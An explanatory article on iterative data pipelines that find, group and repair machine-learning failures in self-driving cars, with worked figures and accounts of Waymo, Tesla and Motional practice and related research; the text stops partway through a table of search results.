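# Iterative data pipelines for detecting and fixing machine-learning failures in safety-critical systems

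## What the loop is and why safety-critical systems need it

Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to examples instead of having a programmer write out rules. Self-driving cars use such models to recognise what is on the road and, increasingly, to choose how to drive. Some medical devices and robots that work near people use them too. These systems are safety-critical, meaning an error can injure or kill someone. A model tends to do well in situations that its examples cover and badly in those with few examples, and no developer can gather examples of everything a car will meet before the car goes into service.

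Developers therefore keep improving the system after release. They collect cases where it failed, organise them into classes, refine the data and models, review whether the changes worked, and repurpose the solved cases as tests and safety evidence. They then repeat the process with the remaining failures. This cycle is the loop, which companies usually call a data engine or data flywheel. A failure is any output or action that breaks a stated safety or performance requirement, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus has failed even if the street is empty.

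### Perception, planning and the operating domain

Perception identifies objects, lanes, signals and free space from sensor data. Planning uses perception's output and predictions of what other road users will do to decide what the vehicle does next.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a car on fire in the road ahead. Perception has to find the burning car, place it in the correct lane and establish whether the lane beside it is free. Missing the car or putting it in the wrong lane is a perception failure. Even when perception gets all of this right, the vehicle can still make a planning failure by driving past the flames in the clear lane, when the better plan is to turn around or take another street. The two failures may look the same from outside, but they need different repairs.

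Planning failures divide further. Many planners generate several candidate paths, score them and pick one. Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026) writes the loss at each decision as the sum of two gaps. The first is the difference in value between the best permissible action and the best candidate the planner generated. The second is the difference in value between that candidate and the one the planner picked. In the burning-car example, the first gap appears if none of the candidates turns around, and the second appears if one does but the planner scores driving past the fire higher.

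A perception error can also disrupt planning indirectly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) quotes an account of a fatal crash in which the software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Its prediction of the pedestrian's path also varied, so the planner had no stable path to plan around. Some newer systems use a single network to turn sensor data into driving actions, an approach called end-to-end driving. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, note that separate modules are easier to interpret but that errors accumulate across the interfaces between them.

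Developers also limit the conditions in which the system may drive. The permitted places, speeds, weather and other conditions make up its operating domain, which engineers often call the "operational design domain", or ODD. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of a system allowed to drive only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Such a limit reduces the range of situations the training data must cover. However, it gives less protection than it may appear to, because the vehicle has to recognise fog or dusk with the same kind of fallible perception it uses for everything else.

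### Why average scores miss rare failures

If a system always fails in a situation that occurs once in 100,000 scenes, fixing that failure completely would raise the share of scenes handled correctly by 0.001 percentage points, say from 99.000% to 99.001%. A test of 10,000 random scenes has about a 90% chance of not including the situation, and even a test of 100,000 has a 37% chance of missing it.

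A large fleet would meet this situation every day. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and Waymo's safety page reports 271.3 million through June. The fleet therefore drove about 50 million miles in a quarter, or about 550,000 a day. At the hypothetical rate of one in 100,000 scenes, and counting each mile as one scene, it would fail in this situation five or six times a day, or about 2,000 times a year. If a scene instead lasts 20 seconds and the cars average 20 miles per hour, the fleet would fail about 50 times a day.

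Measured proportions are close to this. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations. An automated search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded roughly 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage. This was spread over eleven categories, such as construction zones, debris and unusual vehicles, so any single category is rarer still. The cars did not necessarily fail in these scenes, so 0.03% is not a failure rate. The paper also found that the public datasets commonly used to test end-to-end driving consist mostly of ordinary driving.

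Training has a similar bias, because learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over all examples. The National Academies committee points out that this tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says that machine-learning researchers look at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that 95 or 97% accuracy may satisfy the researchers, but safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion. He gave no common unit (per image, per hour, per mile), so the two figures illustrate a difference in ambition more than a measured gap.

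One partial remedy is to test by condition instead of at random. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tested a small pedestrian detector this way on 1,000 street images. He chose 200 images at random and another 200 by a score that favoured risky conditions, such as distant pedestrians or people partly hidden by vehicles. The detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 34.0% of the random set and 98.5% of the risk-guided set. Much of that gap comes from how he counted, because only images tagged with a risky condition could count and 634 of the 1,000 had no such tag. The expected rate for a random sample was therefore about 37% at most. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that engineers who can inspect only a fixed number of images find more of these failures when they name the dangerous conditions first.

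### The National Academies' case for an outer loop

The National Academies committee argued in 2025 that many systems have no fixed list of rare failures that a developer could work through before release. Cars and many robots work in what it calls open worlds, where new kinds of objects and vehicles appear even inside the operating domain. The committee found that these systems need an "outer loop" around ordinary development that detects a novelty, characterises it, collects data on it, and retrains the system to handle it. For a new type of vehicle on the road, this means gathering training data and separate test data, retraining perception to recognise the vehicle, and changing the path planner so that the car behaves sensibly near it. Dietterich told Frueh that developers must also revalidate the system afterwards, and that the loop needs organisational processes as well as automated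 ones.

The first step is the hard part because a neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar and fail to flag it. Engineers can test a novelty detector on examples they have deliberately held out, but this assumes that future novelties will resemble those examples. The committee accepts that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

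This is a reason to learn from operation, because operation tests the assumption. It is also a reason not to rely on the loop alone, because an unnoticed failure never enters it and other road users bear the risk until a repair arrives. Besides retraining, the committee therefore wants cars to slow down and gather more information when uncertainty is high, and Dietterich and Pappas both call for guardrails that catch a model's mistakes. The committee argues for the outer loop on engineering grounds and did not compare accident rates with and without one.

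### The five steps

The table shows the loop as five steps. The step names are descriptive, not a published standard, and companies divide the work differently.

| Step | Input | Output | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Sensor logs; reports from riders, staff and the public | Saved moments of suspected failure | Software on the vehicle and in the data centre, under rules that data engineers set |
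| Organise | Saved moments | Failure classes, ranked by risk | Triage engineers and safety analysts, with the help of search models |
| Refine | A ranked failure class | Corrected labels, new examples, and a changed model, rule or operating limit | Labelling staff; perception and planning engineers |
| Review | The changed system and a held-out failure set | A decision to release, hold back or withdraw the change | A test team separate from the developers; safety managers |
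| Repurpose | The solved failure and the evidence for its repair | Permanent tests, monitors and entries in the safety case | Test and safety-assurance engineers |

A failure class is a group of failures that recur under the same describable condition, such as "misses pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans at night". The held-out failure set contains examples of the class that developers keep out of training and use only to test the repair. Reviewers also look for regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The separation in the review row follows the National Academies committee, which wants the test team to set its own data requirements and collect its own data.

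Other descriptions divide the cycle differently. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the flywheel four stages: flag a misprediction or labelling error in operation, relabel it, retrain and redeploy. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) lists seven: data acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment. The everyday shorthand is "mine, label, retrain and redeploy". Mining covers both collection and the search for further examples during refinement. Labelling and retraining both belong to refinement, and redeployment is one possible outcome of a review. The shorthand has no term for organising or repurposing failures.

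*DriveFoundry* describes a refining step that Xiaomi's engineers repeat in rounds. In each round, they select cases from the latest evaluation and add or correct the annotations. They merge these annotations into the dataset, replacing any older versions. They then train the model on the corrected cases and a sample of older data, called replay, and evaluate it again to find the next set of problems. Replay is meant to preserve abilities that the model could lose if it were trained on the new cases alone.

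Organising failures into groups is a separate step because repairing them one at a time is slow. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show this with a simple model in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*. Suppose there are M undiscovered failing scenarios in K groups of equal size, and each round turns up one of the M scenarios, all equally likely. A developer who repairs only that scenario, and succeeds with probability p, needs on average (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) rounds to clear them all. A developer who repairs the scenario's whole group, and succeeds with probability q, needs (K/q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). With 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups, p = 0.9 and q = 0.45, the first developer needs about 8,300 rounds and the second about 500, even though more than half of the second developer's repairs fail. The first developer spends about half of the 8,300 rounds on the last 24 scenarios,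 because a round seldom turns up one of the few that remain.

The result assumes that the groups are real, that one repair can fix every failure in a group, and that no repair breaks anything else. The advantage also disappears as K approaches M. Chang and colleagues give the example of a driving system that was in a fatal crash with a parked firetruck in 2023 and failed again in 2025 at a parked school bus. No further firetruck crashes came to light, so they infer that the developer had fixed that case but not the broader condition of a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with people nearby. This is plausible, but a lack of reported crashes is weak evidence of what the company repaired.

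### From active learning to Tesla's data engine

The idea of using a model's weaknesses to choose its training data is older than self-driving fleets. In active learning, which researchers had formalised by the mid-1990s, an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would help the model most, and a person labels only those. Hard-negative mining, a related technique, retrains a model on the examples it gets wrong. Bogdoll and colleagues note that the usual form of active learning, designed mainly to cut labelling costs, struggles to find rare cases in a large pool of data. Driving companies had fleets that could supply such a pool, and by 2020 NVIDIA and the robotaxi company Cruise had described systems that ran the whole cycle, from gathering data to deploying the new model.

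The best-known early account of the loop comes from a June 2021 conference talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla put a new vision network through seven rounds. In each round, the network ran in customers' cars in shadow mode, without controlling them, while more than 200 triggers picked out moments worth saving. Engineers then corrected the errors and added data. The final dataset took up 1.5 petabytes and held one million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects, or about 2,800 hours of driving with 6,000 labelled objects per clip. Large offline models did much of the labelling and people cleaned up the results, but Karpathy did not say how much human work this took. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* adds that engineers turned wrong predictions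 into new software tests, an early example of repurposing. The talk describes Tesla in 2021, when it was building driver assistance. By December 2026 it had more than 1,300 robotaxis, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

### Waymo's loop as the company describes it

Waymo describes a current loop more fully in the December 2025 post and in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026. The loop starts with a critic, a model that scores recorded or simulated driving and flags poor behaviour. Waymo runs the critic on its driverless fleet's logs, generates better alternative behaviours for the flagged events, and trains the driving model on them. It then tests the improved model in closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the tested car, and runs the critic again to check the repair.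 Waymo releases the model only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework.

The August post describes some of the work involved. Reports from riders and local communities enter the loop alongside the critic's flags. Auto-labelling, in which large offline models produce the training labels, sorts the extracted data, while engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. The release decision combines measurements with expert judgement. Neither post covers organising in much detail. On repurposing, Waymo writes in the earlier post that versions of the critic automatically build evaluation datasets.

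Waymo also runs what it calls an inner loop, in which the driving model is trained in simulation with rewards and penalties for its actions. The inner loop can run without new events on the road, while the outer loop brings in events from actual driving. The driving model, the simulator and the critic all derive from one underlying model, which may limit how independently the critic can evaluate the driving. In their survey of end-to-end training, Xu and colleagues place Waymo among companies that try to demonstrate safety in simulation before release, and Tesla among those that rely more on extensive driving on real roads and quick updates. They caution that outsiders cannot fully observe either system.

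The same caution applies to Waymo's posts, which are the company's own account of its work. They list the steps in order but don't report how many failures the critic flagged, what share of them retraining fixed, or how many releases the safety review stopped.

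## Collecting failures from operation

An automated car can produce several terabytes of sensor data in an hour of driving, far more than a wireless link can upload on the road, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026). Developers therefore save only selected moments. A rule or small model, called a trigger, selects them based on some sign that the system may have failed. Each sign misses some kinds of failure entirely, so developers use several at once.

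### Human takeovers and hard braking

When a safety driver or owner takes control from the system, the log records the exact time. Hard braking and swerving also mark specific moments in the log, even when the car is empty. *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022), from the robotaxi developer Motional, lists brake taps, swerves and safety-driver takeovers among the events the company's engineers look up in driving logs.

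Braking triggers catch both late detections and unnecessary braking. A closing document from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes complaints about Teslas that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in the lane. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) reports higher crash rates on roads with more hard-braking events. The data came from Android Auto, which connects drivers' phones to their cars, so the finding is better evidence that hard braking indicates a dangerous place than that a particular automated car made a mistake. Braking triggers miss any failure in which the car drives smoothly, such as running a red light at a steady speed.

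Takeover data has a selection bias because it shows where people intervened but not what the system would have done if they had waited. A nervous driver may take over a second before the car would have slowed by itself, while an inattentive driver may not take over at all. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, reports that in 211 of 467 relevant crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Takeover triggers are weakest in such cases. In another 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function. A log could record this as a takeover even though the driver had made no judgement about the system.

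Engineers can correct part of this bias by starting a closed-loop simulation at the moment of the takeover and letting the system keep driving. If it copes in 950 of 1,000 simulated takeovers, the other 50 are the likely failures. The accuracy of this method depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and it can't recover failures in which nobody intervened. It also has no new takeovers to work from once the developer removes the safety driver.

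### Disagreement with the driver or between models

Shadow mode lets developers compare a model's choices with a human driver's without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) classes shadow mode as an error-based trigger, which fires when observed behaviour departs from expected behaviour. It distinguishes error-based triggers from rule-based triggers, which test raw signals such as deceleration, and semantic triggers, which respond to recognised content such as a person or an animal.

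A disagreement between the driver and the model doesn't establish that the model was wrong. People speed and cut corners, and two different lane choices may both be safe. Shadow mode also compares only the next few seconds, because the car follows the human's path rather than the model's. Each comparison starts again from the human's position, so the small errors that would make a model slowly drift out of its lane don't accumulate. The comparison also misses errors that the driver and the model share, such as both overlooking a cyclist.

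Developers can also compare the outputs of two models. Motional runs a large perception system in the cloud on drives that the onboard system has processed. It creates searchable records of objects that the cloud system found but the onboard system missed, and of large errors in the predicted paths of other road users. A similar check compares models that use different sensors on the same car. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) projected the boxes that a lidar model drew around vehicles onto the camera image and flagged any that overlapped no box from the camera model. A flagged box means that at least one of the two models is wrong. The check misses objects that neither model detects, and such shared errors are more likely if both models were trained on the same faulty labels.

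### Low confidence and hand-written rules

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object. A trigger can save data from moments when that score is low or when two labels have nearly equal scores. This finds people in fog, half-hidden vehicles and objects that resemble two categories, but it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Hand-written consistency rules can find some of those. Kang and colleagues call them model assertions, which are short functions that check a model's inputs and outputs and flag probable errors. One rule flags an object that vanishes from a video and reappears almost at once, as a real car would not. Another flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. A medical version flags cases where a heart-rhythm classifier switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds. Each rule took fewer than 60 lines of code.

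In random samples of 50 alarms per rule, 88% to 100% of the alarms pointed to a real model error, depending on the rule. With samples this small, a rule that is right 94% of the time would still score 50 out of 50 about once in 20 tries. In a night-time street video, some of the errors had confidence scores at about the 94th percentile of all detected boxes, so a trigger that flags low-confidence detections would have missed them.

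These percentages describe only the alarms, not the errors that raised none. The vanishing-object rule flags objects that the detector loses for one frame, so it misses a pedestrian whom the detector never finds. It also needs closely spaced frames, so Kang and colleagues could not use it on a driving dataset with only two frames per second. The main limitation is that someone has to think of the rule first.

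### Critics, help requests and outside reports

A critic such as Waymo's scores the driving itself, so it can flag a car running a red light even when there is no braking, flicker or low confidence. It can flag only the kinds of poor driving that its training or instructions cover, and it can catch the red-light violation only if the log shows the light correctly.

Many driverless cars can also request help from a remote worker. These requests help identify blocked lanes, unclear hand signals and other situations in which the software cannot choose a plan, but they miss cases where it chooses a bad one. The number of requests also depends on the software's threshold for requesting help, so a fall may mean better driving or just a higher threshold.

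Riders, police officers and passers-by can notice failures without relying on the car's software. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) collected short written descriptions of how a model had failed. It argues that such reports can reveal failures developers had not considered, because reporters do not share the developers' blind spots. A single report rarely proves a systematic failure, so developers have to gather several and test the pattern. The ten practitioners in the study thought reports worked best where users understand the input and see the output directly. For example, a rider can see that the car ran a red light, but not that its perception system had lost track of a pedestrian for half a second.

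Regulators are making some of these channels formal. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let police send a manufacturer a notice when its car commits a moving violation. The rules also expand what companies must report to the state, including system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles.

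### How a trigger works on the vehicle

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes a trigger for a specific object, such as a tyre lying in the road. Engineers first collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 example images, run them through the neural network that the cars use for driving, and take the output of one of its intermediate layers. They then train a small classifier to recognise tyres from that output.

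If the layer produces 1,024 numbers, the classifier can consist of 1,024 weights and one constant. Computing a score then takes a single weighted sum, because the driving network already computes the layer's output. The company sends the classifier to the cars wirelessly without changing the driving software. Each car scores its camera images on a scale from −1 to 1, whether a person or the system is driving. If the score passes a threshold such as 0.5, the car saves the data and uploads it over Wi-Fi or a cellular network. Other conditions can restrict the trigger to dawn and dusk, or to one capture every 30 minutes. A car might store 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

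The design finds more examples of something engineers already know about, but it does not find unknown failures. It may also be unable to tell a tyre from a shadow if the driving network represents both in nearly the same way. To recover some missed examples, the server described in the patent can instruct other nearby cars to upload their data, regardless of their classifier scores, when enough cars report something at one location. The patent gives no figures for how many tyres or failures the method found.

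An event worth recording has often begun before the trigger fires, so cars need a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data continually overwrites the oldest. When the trigger fires, the software copies the buffer, which might hold the last 30 seconds, to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few more seconds.

*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the car saves its cached data when any trigger fires and records which ones did. False alarms add up across triggers. For example, thirty triggers that each raise one false alarm per 30,000 km together raise one per 1,000 km. A language model turns plain-language requests into triggers. It has to write them in a small, restricted language, which produced more consistent and faster triggers than free-form code,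 with about the same detection performance.

The triggers can run on modest hardware. In *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026) ran three triggers on a small embedded computer: one for braking in the dark, one for rough roads, and one for objects such as people and bicycles. They measured how quickly the triggers reached a decision on recorded camera and motion data. They did not test lidar, which produces far more data, or whether the selected clips improved a driving model.

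When uploads are limited, the system must also choose which clips to send first. In their survey, Xu and colleagues suggest scoring each scene by a weighted sum of its risk, the model's uncertainty about it, and its distance from the existing training data. A scene's score falls as the model learns to handle it. Many anomaly triggers don't adjust this way. *From Big Data to Fast Data* points out that they usually use a fixed definition of normal until the next software update, so they keep saving the same novelty long after the dataset has enough of it. The paper proposes scoring each new moment against what the dataset still lacks, but leaves tests on real vehicles to future work.

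Motional's method works on recorded logs instead. The logs hold sensor data and the onboard software's intermediate results, and the offline system adds hundreds of searchable attributes, such as each road user's speed, lane and distance from the car. Motional's *Learning With Every Mile Driven* (2021) gives the example of a query for jaywalking pedestrians close to the car whose movements the software predicted badly. Engineers can run the same query on each new drive. They can also run new queries on old drives, whereas a trigger on the vehicle can only catch events that happen after it is installed. But the company must first record and store the drives, which is more practical for a test fleet than for millions of customers' cars.

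### A worked example

Suppose a fleet drives 1,000,000 km a day and has one failure per 100,000 km. Its trigger catches 80% of failures and raises one false alarm per 1,000 km. A second, slower filter keeps 90% of the failures that reach it and 2% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real failures per day | False alarms per day | Share of saved cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 10 | – | – |
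| After the trigger | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| After the second filter | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |

If a person needs five minutes for each case, the 1,008 cases from the trigger take 84 hours of work a day, and the 27 from the second filter take a little over two. The trigger and the second filter together miss 2.8 failures a day, or about 1,000 a year. The trigger misses two of those 2.8, so improving the second filter can't recover them.

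The location of the second filter affects how much data the cars must upload. If the cars average 40 km/h and record 3 terabytes an hour, the fleet produces 75,000 terabytes a day. A 30-second clip takes 25 gigabytes, so 1,008 clips take about 25 terabytes and 27 clips take 0.7 terabytes. A filter in the data centre can use a much larger model, but the cars must first upload all 1,008 clips instead of only 27. One compromise is to upload a few compressed images from each case and request the full clip only if the filter keeps the case.

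The same trigger becomes less efficient as the fleet gets safer. If repairs cut the failure rate to one per 1,000,000 km, the two stages leave about 21 cases a day, of which 0.7 are real failures. Reviewers then look at 29 cases for each real failure instead of four. Raising the threshold would reduce their work but miss more of the remaining failures.

### Errors that raise no signal

The hardest failures to collect are confident errors. For example, a driverless car might mistake a road worker's hand-held stop sign for an advertisement, with every model on board making the same error at high confidence in every frame. If nobody is in its way, the car drives past smoothly. The recording then contains no braking, flickering predictions, request for help or disagreement with a human driver that could flag the error.

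A developer can't find out how often this happens from the trigger's own records, because they contain only what the trigger caught, so the 80% in the worked example is an assumption. Testing the trigger on a library of past failures will probably give too high a figure, because earlier triggers supplied much of the library.

Random sampling gives a less biased estimate. The car saves some moments at random, and people or stronger offline models check them for failures. This works well for exposing frequent silent errors but poorly for measuring rare ones, which seldom turn up, as with random test scenes. The trigger in the example misses two failures in 1,000,000 km, so reviewers would need to check about 1,500,000 km of random driving for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If they check 10,000 km and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence only that failures occur less often than about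 once per 3,300 km. For this fleet, that would still allow 300 a day.

Sampling by dangerous condition, as Hüger did with street images, makes the task manageable. Suppose one kilometre in 10,000 passes a road worker with a sign, which gives 100 km of such driving a day, and the car fails on average once in those 100 km. Reviewing 300 km of this driving gives a 95% chance of finding a failure. Engineers have to find these places without relying on the perception system that misreads them, for instance by using city records of roadworks. This method covers only the conditions engineers think of, so they should also keep some purely random samples. Kang and colleagues do something similar when choosing data to label, picking a quarter of each round at random, spread evenly over their rules. This ensures that neglected rules are still sampled, but it covers only data that some rule has flagged.

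Failures reported by riders and police, or recorded by fixed cameras and cameras on school buses, give another estimate of the total. Suppose that in a month the trigger catches 240 real failures and these outside sources provide 20 confirmed ones. If engineers find that the trigger also saved 16 of those 20, its estimated catch rate is 80%, and the estimated total is 240 ÷ 0.8, or 300 failures. If it saved only 10, the estimated catch rate is 50% and the estimated total is 480. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

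With 16 out of 20 caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The method also assumes that whether a person notices a failure is unrelated to whether the trigger catches it. This is doubtful, because people and the trigger both pick up violent braking and may both miss a quiet error. The estimated catch rate is then too high, so the estimated total is best read as a minimum.

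Overlap between real reporting channels complicates the calculation further. NHTSA's Autopilot summary lists 12 crashes from complaints to the agency, 259 from the manufacturer, 10 from early-warning data and 421 from other sources, mainly mandatory crash reports and the media. These counts add up to 702 but cover only 467 distinct crashes. Tesla itself files many of the mandatory reports, so the channels are not independent, and a calculation that assumes they are would give too low a total.

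### What to save, and the limits of privacy

A photograph of a tyre is enough to label it, but replaying a failure with new software requires synchronised data from every sensor, the sensor calibration and the map in use. The recording must start early enough for the software to reconstruct the surroundings before the failure. To learn which part of the system failed, engineers also need the recorded outputs of perception, prediction and planning. Motional stores such intermediate results with its sensor data.

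Karpathy's patent adds a list of smaller items, including the speed, steering, braking, weather, time and location, whether the system was driving, and the identifiers of the driving network, the trigger and the firmware. The identifiers are easy to neglect, but without them an engineer can't tell whether a failure belongs to the current software or an earlier release. Missing data can make even a serious event useless. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, some because the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was off, and others because there was too little data to judge.

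The same recordings show faces, number plates, homes and daily routes. According to the patent, the company may anonymise location data and may require drivers to opt in, but pedestrians have no such choice. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary. These limits are hard to reconcile with a test library meant to last for years.

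Anonymising a clip can also remove useful information. Blurring a face can hide which way a pedestrian is looking, and removing the exact location makes it harder to match the clip to a map. A developer can keep the original clip for a short period with restricted access, extract the positions and movements of everyone in it, and then keep only the extracted data. This is enough to retest a planner, but a new perception model requires the original images.

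## Organising failures into classes and ranking them

The fleet in the collection example saves 27 suspected failures a day, or about 10,000 a year, of which some 2,600 are real. Simulation adds many more. Waymo says it runs its critic on millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Engineers can't plan a separate repair for every clip, so they need a list of perhaps 20 to 50 failure classes, each with a description, example clips and an estimate of the harm it causes.

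### Tags, embeddings and clusters

The simplest way to find a class is to sort failures by recorded attributes, such as speed, weather or the size of an object in the image. *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles* (Alavian, Cui and Wang, 2022) describes how engineers did this at Woven Planet, Toyota's automated-driving company. Their planner had too many front collisions in testing, and the overall score did not show why. They sorted thousands of scenes by the number of frames with a front collision, and saw that the car often failed to stop behind the vehicle ahead. After they added training scenes of cars slowing behind a lead vehicle, front collisions fell by two-thirds. The paper gives no counts, and the engineers did not test whether adding the same number of ordinary scenes would have helped.

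Engineers can sort failures only by attributes that someone has recorded, and logs don't record details such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress. They can instead compare clips by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes for each image or clip. The network is trained to give similar scenes similar numbers. Engineers usually measure similarity by treating two lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, computes comparable embeddings for text and images, so an engineer can type "mattress" and retrieve the closest images.

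A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups. K-means, for example, starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its embeddings and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. These groups reflect how scenes look, which may have little to do with why the system failed. Ten scenes of rain at night can form one group even if the car missed a cyclist in five and braked for a reflection in the other five.

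Researchers studied this problem for several years under the name slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clustered images by their embeddings, correct labels and model predictions, so that images in the same cluster looked alike and failed alike. It then described each cluster with the phrase whose embedding was closest to it. It recovered 36% of 1,235 known slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices from two such tools and asked them to work out where an object detector did badly. The tools gave some benefit over a naive baseline, but people still struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a set of images.

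### Grouping failures by written explanations

Newer methods write the hypothesis with a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and outputs text. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses such a model to explain each failure, then groups the explanations instead of the images.

The software starts at the frame where the failure happens and moves backwards and forwards through the video. It keeps a frame only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from that of the last frame it kept, so ten seconds of standing still may leave a single frame. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes what happened in these frames and infers a likely cause. OpenAI's o4-mini sorts all the explanations into classes and gives each class a name, a description and keywords. Because the result depends on how the instructions are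 worded, o4-mini repeats the sorting with several rewordings and merges the lists of classes. Finally, it assigns every failure to the classes that fit and marks those that fit none, which may be the first examples of a new class.

Gupta and colleagues checked the method most closely on kitchen robots, using 100 simulated videos and 30 real ones for which experts had already written the causes and defined eight failure modes. A language model judged that Gemini's explanation matched the expert's in 76% of the simulated failures but only 57% of the real ones. Four other models scored between 10% and 46% on the simulated set. Newer models may well do better.

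The classes were better than the individual explanations. The merged list scored 1.00 on coverage, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a list captures the experts' eight failure modes. Single runs averaged 0.90, and BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters texts by their embeddings, scored 0.63. A language model also produced the similarity ratings used to calculate these scores. The method assigned failures to classes with an F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for choosing the class with the most similar embedding. F1 combines precision, the share of assignments that are right, with recall, the share of true members found.

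The driving test used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, all with human drivers, because no comparable public collection of automated-driving failures exists. The method produced classes such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, which resemble those in the US Department of Transportation's list of pre-crash situations. The driving test had no expert labels to score these classes against.

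In the remaining test, a robot steered by camera through a simulated office building. Its collisions fell into classes such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. Gupta and colleagues used these classes to pick risky parts of the building, collected 40,000 extra training samples there and retrained the robot. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with a fall to 34% when the same number of extra samples was spread evenly over the building.

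This is direct evidence that classes can guide a repair, but it comes from one simulated robot. The paper does not give the number of test runs. With 50 runs for each version, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 18% and 34% about 7% of the time, while with 200 runs it would do so very rarely. The experiment also does not show how much the class names contributed, since collecting the same number of samples around the crash sites without grouping the crashes might have worked as well.

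Gupta and colleagues also gave the list of classes to a vision-language model for detecting imminent collisions. On 200 dashcam videos, its F1 score was 71% with the list and 54% without it. On 200 videos from a different collection, it was 78% with the list and 70% without. Because only the list changed, this comparison isolates its effect better than the retraining experiment does.

### Finding the other members of a class

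To estimate how common a class is, engineers have to find its other members in stored driving data. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Semantic-Drive*, built a search system for this that runs on a single consumer graphics card. An object detector first lists candidate objects, including those with a confidence as low as 0.15. Three vision-language models then check that list against the images and describe the scene using a fixed set of tags. Another language model reconciles their answers, and a rule-based check penalises any answer that mentions objects the earlier steps don't support.

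Guillen-Perez tested the system on 108 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore.

| Search method | Recall | Precision | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the dataset's own tags | 0.602 | 0.406 | under 0.1 s |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.475 | 0.683 | 0.2 s |
| Best single vision-language model with the detector | 0.932 | 0.714 | 31.5 s |
| Full system | 0.966 | 0.712 | about 60 s |

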